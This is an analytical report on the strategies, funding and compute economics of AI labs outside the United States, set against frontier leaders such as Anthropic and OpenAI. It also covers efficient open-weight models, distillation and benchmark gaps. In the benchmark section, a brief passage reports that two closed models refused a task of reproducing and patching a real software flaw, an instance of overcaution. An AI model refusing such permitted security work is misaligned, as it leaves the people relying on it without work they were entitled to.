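# Should AI labs outside the United States chase the frontier or specialize?

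## The labs and the choice they face

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world. Some of the best-known other developers of large models are outside the United States, including Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. They have far less money. The consultancy BCG (2026) estimates that in early 2026 Mistral had roughly 2% of OpenAI's revenue and had raised roughly 2% as much capital. A lab in that position has to choose between training general models that keep close to the American leaders and making something narrower that the leaders do not offer.

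Governments have a stake in the labs' choice because who could switch off large AI models matters more as hospitals, financial markets and armed forces come to rely on them. The United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited by Fortune (2026), and Cohere and Mistral are among the few prominent companies building large models anywhere else.

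### How a lab trains, adapts and serves a model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. The lab feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. As a rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. One modern AI chip, running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 700 years to do this, while 4,000 chips wired together would take a little over two months.

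The final training run is the one that produces the released model. A lab's R&D compute consists of that run plus the many experiments and the data generation and filtering that come before it.

Next the lab trains the raw model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as computer code, until it follows instructions and can work through jobs with many steps. This stage also needs chips, because the model has to produce a great many trial answers. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten this stage. Customers can also adapt a finished model. A bank, for example, might continue the training on its own documents for a tiny fraction of the original cost.

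Serving a model, or inference, means running it to answer requests. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, which is trivial for one reply but adds up to an enormous amount of computation across millions of users. The weights also have to fit in the chips' fast memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so a single copy often spans several chips.

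A lab pays for training before it earns anything, while its inference costs grow with sales. Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their finances when they listed on the stock market in January 2026, and Epoch AI sorted their spending by purpose. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference, against revenue of $53 million. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference, against revenue of $27 million. With staff and other costs added, MiniMax spent nearly six times its revenue and Z.ai more than eleven times. Labs at this stage depend on investors' money, and they spend the largest share of it on compute for R&D rather than for serving customers.

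### The frontier, and the labs behind it

A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability of any model at the time, and a frontier lab trains such models generation after generation. That level changes over time, but lawmakers prefer a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 sets one at 10^26 training operations, about eleven times the example above. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used that threshold in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral and Cohere both fell below it on outside estimates of their computing, so France and Canada count as middle powers, which are significant economies that host no frontier lab.

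A threshold of this kind is based on the resources used to build a model. A lab that trains efficiently may come close to the leaders with far fewer resources, so capability is the better yardstick here. People usually express the gap in months. BCG put Mistral three to ten months behind, on an index that did not yet include Mistral Large 3. A fast-follower deliberately stays some months behind the frontier and reaches each level of capability more cheaply than the leader did. BCG applies the term to China's whole approach to frontier models.

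Many followers also give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run, sometimes under licence limits. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and developers have since been free to alter the model and host it themselves. The lab cannot recall a copy once it has been downloaded, and it does not automatically earn anything when others run the model.

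Independence is a lab's ability to set its own research, sales and release policy without the consent of a rival, a supplier, a dominant investor or a foreign government. Sovereign AI is about the user. A state or organisation has it to the degree that it can run and control its AI without another state's or vendor's permission. Either can exist without the other. A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model still has sovereign AI after an American company buys the lab that made the model, and a fully independent lab may have customers who depend entirely on its servers.

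### Who the labs are

| Lab | Home | Latest funding or listing | Main line of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | €3bn at more than €21bn, September 2026 | Open-weight models, computing capacity and deployment for companies and governments |
| Cohere, merging with Aleph Alpha | Canada and Germany | First close of a round of up to C$7bn at C$35.7bn, October 2026 | Business models that customers can run in their own systems |
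| DeepSeek | China | Reported CNY105.5bn (about $15.7bn) at $91.7bn, November 2026 | Low-cost open-weight general models |
| Moonshot AI | China | $3.5bn at $35bn, July 2026 | The Kimi assistant and paid access to its models |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Listed January 2026; worth about $80bn in June | Open-weight general models for business customers |
| MiniMax | China | Listed January 2026 | General and video models, consumer apps |
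| Sakana AI | Japan | Private, venture-backed | Research on combining existing models; AI for Japanese companies |
| Sarvam AI | India | Private, with computing from a government programme | Models for Indian languages |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | Owned by the state's Public Investment Fund | Data centres, and Arabic models |

Some of these sums are firmer than others. Mistral's figure comes from the company itself, whose *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung Electronics as lead investor and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the new investors. The round nearly doubled Mistral's valuation, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026).

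Cohere's C$7 billion is a fundraising target. The company declined to say how much investors had committed, though its finance chief told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it" (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). The German retailer Schwarz Group leads that round, and the Canadian government has agreed to put in up to $1.14 billion. Cohere had revenue of $240 million in 2025. Its partner Aleph Alpha, a German maker of small language models for companies and public agencies, had raised only about $126 million in venture funding before the two signed their merger agreement (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*).

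There is less evidence about DeepSeek, which has not disclosed how much it raised in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* draws on registration records, which show that the new investors' vehicle holds 17.3% of the company. The CNY105.5 billion figure is the last of several targets from earlier reports.

Moonshot's figures come from unnamed people close to the deal, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline number is in Singapore dollars. A further round opened at $50 billion in August, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). Moonshot's business was still small in the spring. *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (李, 2026), in a Chinese business daily, reported that its annual recurring revenue,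 meaning current subscription and contract income as a yearly rate, passed $200 million in April. Z.ai's revenue was also small relative to its $80 billion valuation, a June figure from *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). It had taken in $27 million in half a year. Investors are paying for a place in a future market, and they could change their minds quickly.

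The Chinese start-ups have high valuations but are still capital-constrained, meaning that their research plans depend on how much money they can raise or earn. A high valuation does not by itself pay for chips. In December 2025 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote to staff that a new $500 million round would go towards expanding the company's stock of chips "more aggressively" and speeding up work on K3, so the pace of its next model depended at least in part on that funding. MiniMax and Z.ai were in the same position when they listed, with costs many times their revenue.

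Alibaba and ByteDance also train large models, but they do not belong in this group because they are established technology giants that can fund research from their other businesses. Alibaba is itself an investor in Moonshot. ByteDance's difficulty is access to chips, which more money would not solve. It is Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, but according to BCG it still lacks permission to deploy the high-end chips that Washington has recently allowed into China.

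DeepSeek is harder to classify. It took no outside funding until June 2026, when it closed a round of more than $7 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). If the November reports are right, the company raised over $22 billion within about half a year. That probably eases the constraint for about one model generation, although BCG expects the largest American technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026 alone.

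### Four options, usually mixed

A lab with less money than the leaders can release efficient open-weight models that trail the frontier by some months and cost much less to make. It can sell control by supplying models that companies or governments run on their own terms and on machines they trust. It can build for particular languages or narrow tasks, where a small model with the right data may do better than a large general one. Or it can try to raise enough money to match the leaders at the frontier.

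Few labs keep to one of these. Mistral publishes open weights, sells customers control over their data, models, computing and finished systems, and plans to spend much of its new funding on frontier research. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, described its product in Fortune (2026) as models that companies and governments "can take full custody of". Cohere also makes specialised models for translation, search and reading documents, but its latest funding is meant to support an ambition to build frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*. DeepSeek became known as a low-cost follower, but Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly assured investors in May that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence.

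Labs have a sound economic reason to mix strategies. The same trained weights can attract developers, run in a ministry's data centre and serve as the base for a legal or medical model, so a lab can use one expensive training run for several purposes. The strategies compete for money when the lab draws up its next budget, because the same funds pay for the engineers who install models at customers' sites and the chips for the next run.

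### How the question arose

Before Cohere presented itself as a specialist, its October 2023 submission to a United States Senate forum, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), introduced it as a "frontier foundational model developer" whose models competed with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It already sold to businesses, and it promoted its independence on the grounds that, unlike those rivals, it had not taken billions from one of the technology giants. Six months later Goldman (2024), in *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion*, still counted it among OpenAI's top competitors in the race for the most capable language models. In August 2025, Reuters' *AI startup Cohere valued at $6.8 billion in latest fundraising* (2025) distinguished Cohere from OpenAI as a builder of models specifically for enterprises.

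Mistral gives a similar history of the whole industry, in which companies first competed to build the most powerful model and customers now ask how to use AI without surrendering control of it. This account suits Mistral, which cannot outspend its rivals, but the concern about control has some basis. In June 2026 an American export directive led to the suspension of one of Anthropic's models for every customer. Fortune (2026), writing about the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, said the middle powers want to make sure "they're not left out" of the AI race and do not expect to win it.

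The Chinese start-ups instead kept releasing general models, and in July 2026 K3 approached the performance of the frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three months later, Cohere resumed talking about the frontier. The retreat of 2024 and 2025 therefore looks less final than it did, at least in ambition, and any lab that can find the money can again choose between chasing the frontier and specialising.

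It is also unclear whether a lab on any of these four paths can stay independent and control its own research, sales and releases. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of the industry trains on, owns shares in both Mistral and Cohere, and governments and large industrial groups supply much of the rest of the new capital. If most of these labs cannot stay independent, or if they survive by leaving the most capable models to others, how many companies and states will control frontier AI?

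## What it costs to reach the frontier and stay there

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate the cost of staying at the frontier from leaks and scattered disclosures. In October 2026, Anthropic published its stock-market listing prospectus, which includes its quarterly spending on compute. The MiniMax and Z.ai listings had already disclosed the same kind of cost at a far smaller scale. Outsiders can now use these figures to estimate how much a smaller lab can do with its money.

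### How capital, compute and revenue feed one another

A frontier lab first spends its capital on computing power, and it doesn't need the full price upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, in which Anthropic promised to rent more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for five years. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal, which buys the machines and repays the lenders from Anthropic's rent. Broadcom, which benefits commercially when more TPUs are used, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last.

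Lenders put up nearly $50 billion, including loans for the data centres, for a programme that Anthropic announced when it earned less than $9 billion a year. A smaller lab could borrow this way only if lenders trusted it to pay its future rent, or if a rich supplier backed those payments.

A lab with more chips can build more capable models, because it can train larger models for longer and test more research ideas beforehand. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than this capacity, about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to R&D and the rest to serving customers.

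Better models bring in revenue, sometimes suddenly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. One explanation it considers is that coding agents became good enough for serious work around the end of 2025. Every other company that mainly develops models, including Mistral and the Chinese start-ups, was still earning less than $1 billion a year at the last count. The two leaders' figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers and OpenAI counts only its own share.

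Revenue covers some of a lab's costs and helps it raise more capital, because investors treat it as evidence of larger sales to come. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* repeats a joke that labs earn money from inference mainly to persuade investors to fund bigger training runs. Anthropic had raised $126.8 billion by the second quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook (2026).

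A lab such as Mistral goes through the same cycle with less money at every step. It trains a weaker model, sells less of it and has less to show its next investors, so its disadvantage can grow from one generation to the next. It can avoid this only by finding customers who do not need the strongest model, or investors who have reasons other than revenue to fund it.

### What the leaders spend

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) compares that quarter with the whole of 2023, when the company spent $433 million. The quarterly figure annualizes to close to $40 billion, roughly 90 times the 2023 total, which is about fourfold growth a year over a little more than three years.

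OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Mistral's €3 billion funding round of September 2026 was worth $3.3 billion to $3.6 billion, at $1.10 to $1.20 to the euro. It would have paid for about one month of Anthropic's compute, which cost an average of $3.3 billion a month in the same quarter.

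That comparison is a little unfair to Mistral, because Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving far more customers. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If R&D still takes 60% of Anthropic's compute spending, Mistral's round would cover a little under two months of Anthropic's R&D compute. Mistral also has to pay its staff and build data centres from that money.

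### How small a part the final run is

Public discussion of what a model cost usually refers to its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of a lab's R&D compute budget such runs take up. For each model that MiniMax and Z.ai released, they started from the number of arithmetic operations in its training and converted it into money:

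cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu based their estimates on Nvidia's H800 chip, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The 100-billion-parameter model in the previous section needs 9 × 10^24 operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the formula gives about 10 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $20 million.

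They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges, added up the costs of the training runs and divided the total by the R&D compute spending in the companies' listing documents. Because a lab pays for research some months before a release, they matched each year of spending with models released one quarter later. For OpenAI, they used an older Epoch AI estimate for 2024 of about $5 billion for R&D compute and $500 million for final training runs.

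Final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The labs spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's spending figure covers only the computing services it bought from others, so its true R&D spending was probably higher and the share spent on final training runs lower. For a typical lab, a range of 10% to 20% is a safer guide than any of the three figures.

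### What Mistral Large 4 probably cost

Mistral trained Large 4, its biggest model so far, on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. Training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), which rounds the number of chips to 4,000. Sixty days on 3,800 chips comes to about 5.5 million GPU-hours.

The chips were in Mistral's own data centres, so the company paid no hourly rent, but a rental price indicates what the same run would cost another lab. The assumed rate of $3 to $5 an hour is higher than Denain and Wu's range for the H800 because Blackwell chips are faster and rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. At that rate, the run would cost $16 million to $27 million.

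Mistral's own cost may have been lower. A one-gigawatt data centre takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the building cost is spread over five years and each chip, with its share of the equipment, uses 2 kilowatts, the total is about $2 per GPU-hour before interest.

Dividing the price of the run by the shares above gives an estimate of the R&D compute behind the model, including the run itself.

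| Final run's share of R&D compute | If the run cost $16 million | If the run cost $27 million |
|---|---|---|
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | $71 million | $119 million |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | $130 million | $220 million |
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | $167 million | $281 million |

Mistral therefore probably used between $70 million and $280 million worth of computing to develop Large 4. Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on compute in the third quarter, so even the highest estimate is less than three days of Anthropic's spending.

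This range excludes the costs of staff, licensed or commissioned data, and serving the finished model. Mistral's science team has about 300 people, who would cost $90 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each, more than three times the highest price in the range. Staff and other non-compute costs make up around two-fifths of all spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's breakdown.

The estimate assumes that Mistral had failed runs at the same rate as the other three labs, so one large failure could push the true cost above the range. The cost of the run itself was also not final, because Mistral planned to continue reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error on checkable tasks, during the three-week preview.

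### Why a cheap run does not buy a place at the frontier

For about the price of a large office building, a lab can develop a model that it considers comparable to the best open-weight models. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because the lab has to discover how to improve the next model before anyone else has shown what works.

A follower can skip some of this exploration by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves or learning that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three labs are too few to settle the question. Any saving ends when a follower reaches the frontier, because it no longer has a leader to learn from.

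Reinforcement learning makes each step more expensive because chips sit idle more often while the model generates its trial answers. Denain and Wu assumed much lower utilisation for this stage than for ordinary training, so the same number of operations can easily cost more than twice as much. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, expects Large 4 to improve as this training finishes and the company adds capacity. If he is right, the model's shortcomings at its preview were partly due to a limited computing budget.

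Researchers have also come to use a lot of compute through coding agents. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent inference a day in August 2026, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Total use was recently doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

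If Mistral's 300 scientists each used $600 of agent time a day over 250 working days, it would cost $45 million a year, well above the price of the Large 4 run. That figure uses list prices, as Emberson does, and a lab running its own models pays less. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these measures of activity. Still, Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to the best models and large inference budgets could widen the leaders' advantage. A lab with little money has to buy weaker agents or fewer hours of good ones.

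A larger lab also learns more from its customers. Their requests show where a model fails, and the lab can build training tasks around those failures if its contracts allow. More than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A small lab is at less of a disadvantage here than in buying chips, because one industrial partner may have data that never reaches a general chatbot. Mistral worked with companies in fields including finance, manufacturing and shipping to train Large 4.

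### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The cost of matching a given past model keeps falling. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's study of frontier labs' compute. Better software and system design add to the savings. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Together with cheaper chips, this would cut the cost of a fixed amount of agent work by more than half in a year.

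Labs that rent their chips have not received the full gain, because spot prices for compute rose more than 40% from their low point in February 2026. Anthropic's customers did benefit from contract discounts and price cuts on new model versions, which reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

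Cheaper computing has not lowered the cost of being at the frontier. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) points out that usage is growing faster than unit costs are falling, so total spending continues to rise. The leaders use each efficiency gain to build a stronger model, while followers can use the same gain to match the previous level for less money.

If the cost of training to a given level also fell by a little more than half each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget would need nearly three years to reach the leader's current level.

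Yet in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, scored as well as the best closed models had only six to seven months earlier. Training may be getting cheaper faster than inference, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a short lag. Z.ai and its peers probably also save a great deal by building on the leaders' discoveries.

### How secure the leaders' money is

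The leaders' spending may not be sustainable. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and Nolan reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. The operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the company still made a profit.

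The return on compute is a better sign of strain. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. By the third quarter this had fallen to about $1.70. The company had run short of capacity and paid $5 billion for short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

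Anthropic is now replacing that capacity with long-term contracts, which creates a different risk. Its purchase and lease commitments were $900.9 billion in November, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September. The company's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so if sales stopped growing, that year's payments would take 87% of revenue, compared with the 58% spent on compute in the third quarter.

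Anthropic has $895.4 billion in commitments and expects to make another $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic does not use. Anthropic therefore needs several more years of fast growth.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $40 billion in August, below the $50 billion it expects to spend on compute this year. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had raised $122 billion and planned to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade, and described profitability as a distant prospect.

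Investors have treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently. Demand for OpenAI's shares weakened in the spring because of its heavy spending, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in the second quarter to around $2 trillion in October, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. PitchBook calculated that even the $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at least four times the current rate.

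The suppliers that support these deals also face financial limits. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Lenders are still willing to fund frontier compute, and Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on it. If lenders pulled back, the leaders would probably cut spending on research before spending on the inference that earns their revenue. The frontier would then advance more slowly, and followers that still had money would partly catch up, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability would continue to fall. Leaders bound by contracts for chips they no longer needed might also rent them out, which would make compute cheaper for everyone else. Anthropic already rents data centres from SpaceX, which built them for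 its own AI lab.

But the same funding squeeze would hit many of the followers sooner. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it had committed to spend over the following year. MiniMax and Z.ai were spending many times their revenue when they listed, and investors who had lost faith in Anthropic would be unlikely to keep funding such losses. Followers would also have fewer of the leaders' discoveries to copy. A squeeze would probably narrow the capability gap between the leaders and the few followers that had just raised money or had state backing, and force several of the others to stop competing.

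## Following the frontier with efficient open-weight models

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral all release general models that trail the best American ones by months. They can afford to build them because followers have less to discover themselves, and because their models need far less computing per token than their size suggests. Making money from these models is harder, since the labs give away what they paid to develop.

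### Why following costs less than leading

Final training runs take up only 10% to 20% of a typical lab's R&D compute, so a lab that follows the frontier saves mainly on experiments. Suppose a lab would spend $200 million on R&D compute, including $20 million on the final run. If knowing which ideas work halves the other $180 million, the lab spends $110 million in total.

Published methods save even more, because the follower can copy them directly. Z.ai built DeepSeek's sparse attention into GLM-5, as Artificial Analysis noted in *GLM-5* (2026). With ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples this part of the work. DeepSeek added a scoring step that uses little compute to pick out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the model does the full comparison only on those. Because DeepSeek had already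 spent the money to find out that this works at scale, Z.ai only had to fit it into its own design.

Moonshot published even more with Kimi K3. Besides the weights, it released a technical report, fast attention code, a library for moving data between experts (explained below) and tools for running agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot says the new architecture yields 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. If that is even partly right, every other follower can now get part of the gain with some engineering work, as can OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish much less themselves.

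### The mixture-of-experts saving in Mistral Large 4

In each layer of a dense model, every token passes through one large block of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters and that its router picks 4 of 128 experts, while one shared expert handles every token. Including the attention layers, which also process every token, 49 billion parameters are active for each token, just under 5% of the total.

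Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations to process a token, at two operations per active parameter. A dense model of the same size would need 2.1 trillion, about 21 times as many. The ratio is the same in training. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips for roughly two months, and training the dense model on the same text would have taken those chips about three and a half years.

The real advantage is smaller than that, because a dense model of equal quality would not need a trillion parameters. Engineers sometimes estimate the dense model's size by taking the square root of the product of the total and active parameter counts. For Large 4, this gives about 227 billion parameters and a saving of less than fivefold. The rule has little theory behind it, but its estimate is probably closer to the truth than a 21-fold saving.

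Z.ai and Moonshot use the same approach. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.3 at 753 billion parameters with 40 billion active (*GLM-5.3*), and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion with 104 billion active (*Kimi K3*). The leaders can do the same, so the design makes it cheaper to enter the race without giving followers an advantage.

Using only a few experts per token also doesn't reduce the memory a model needs, because the router may send a token to any expert, so the whole model has to stay loaded. GLM-5, at 744 billion parameters, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and at the same two bytes per parameter Large 4 would need 2.1 terabytes. Small batches are also inefficient. When Large 4 processes 32 tokens at once, the average expert receives only one of them, and a chip that loads an expert's parameters to handle a single token wastes most of its time. Hosts with thousands of simultaneous users avoid this,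 but a company that runs the model for a few hundred employees gets much less of the saving in computation.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation lowers the cost of training after the main run. The lab collects tasks, has a stronger model answer them, discards the wrong or clumsy answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. In the original version of the technique, the lab's model also learns from the probabilities that the stronger model assigned to every possible next token. The lab can get those probabilities if the stronger model is open-weight, but it usually gets only the text from a closed model.

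DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one version with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other by distillation, using about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the reinforcement-learning version solved 47% of the problems and the distilled version 72.6%. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, while a worked answer gives it something to learn from at every token.

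The examples are cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). If each of 800,000 answers ran to 5,000 tokens, they would cost $80,000 in total. Agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would bring that to $1.6 million, still a small fraction of what Mistral probably spent on developing Large 4. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs, so for a law-abiding lab the obstacle is more legal than financial.

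A distilled model learns how the teacher behaves on the kinds of tasks in its training set. It picks up much less of the teacher's general knowledge, and it may fail on unfamiliar problems that the teacher would solve. Labs that follow the frontier therefore need a strong model of their own to start from, and they usually add reinforcement learning after distillation.

### How far behind the open models are

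The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the most widely used overall comparison, its Intelligence Index. It revises the index often, and scores drop when the tests get harder, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Version 5.0.1 combines nine sets of tests, with a quarter of the weight each on office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The tests are mostly in English, so the score of Mistral's Large 4 doesn't reflect its training on more than 160 languages.

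Only scores in the same column of this table are comparable.

| Model | Weights | Version 4.3, September–October 2026 | Version 5, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised for 4 November | 55 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 53 | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 40 | |
| Muse Ember | Closed | | 36 |
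| GLM-5.3 | Open | | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | | 26 |

Mistral Large 4 scores six points lower than GLM-5.3 and has well under half the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in November that even Meta's low-cost Muse Ember beats both open models. Kimi K3 should rank close to GLM-5.3, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the two tied on the index in August, both at full effort. DeepSeek's score of 40 dates from September, and the company has since updated the model.

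Large 4 performs unevenly across fields. Raschka (2026), who maintains a public gallery of model designs, broke its score down into 40.6 for office work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Mistral's announcement calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, which can be true despite the low coding score because the coding tests are very hard for all open models. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4, 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 17.8% for GLM-5.3 and 17.3% for Kimi K3. Large 4's lead of 0.4 points over DeepSeek is negligible.

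Mistral also commissioned blind comparisons of code, in which graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases each, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%. Mistral promotes the model most heavily for cybersecurity, but its own chart shows Large 4 at 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. Large 4 had the highest score of any model, 82%, on one test of reproducing and patching a real flaw. Mistral acknowledges that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on that test because they refused the task, so those scores don't measure their skill.

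The three extra weeks of reinforcement learning before the weights were released had a narrow effect. By Mistral's figures, the training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, from 28% to 41%. That test makes up 10% of the index, so the improvement is worth 1.3 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, the overall score rose by about one point, from 25 to 26, so there is little sign of progress on the other tests.

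### The American government's test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months.

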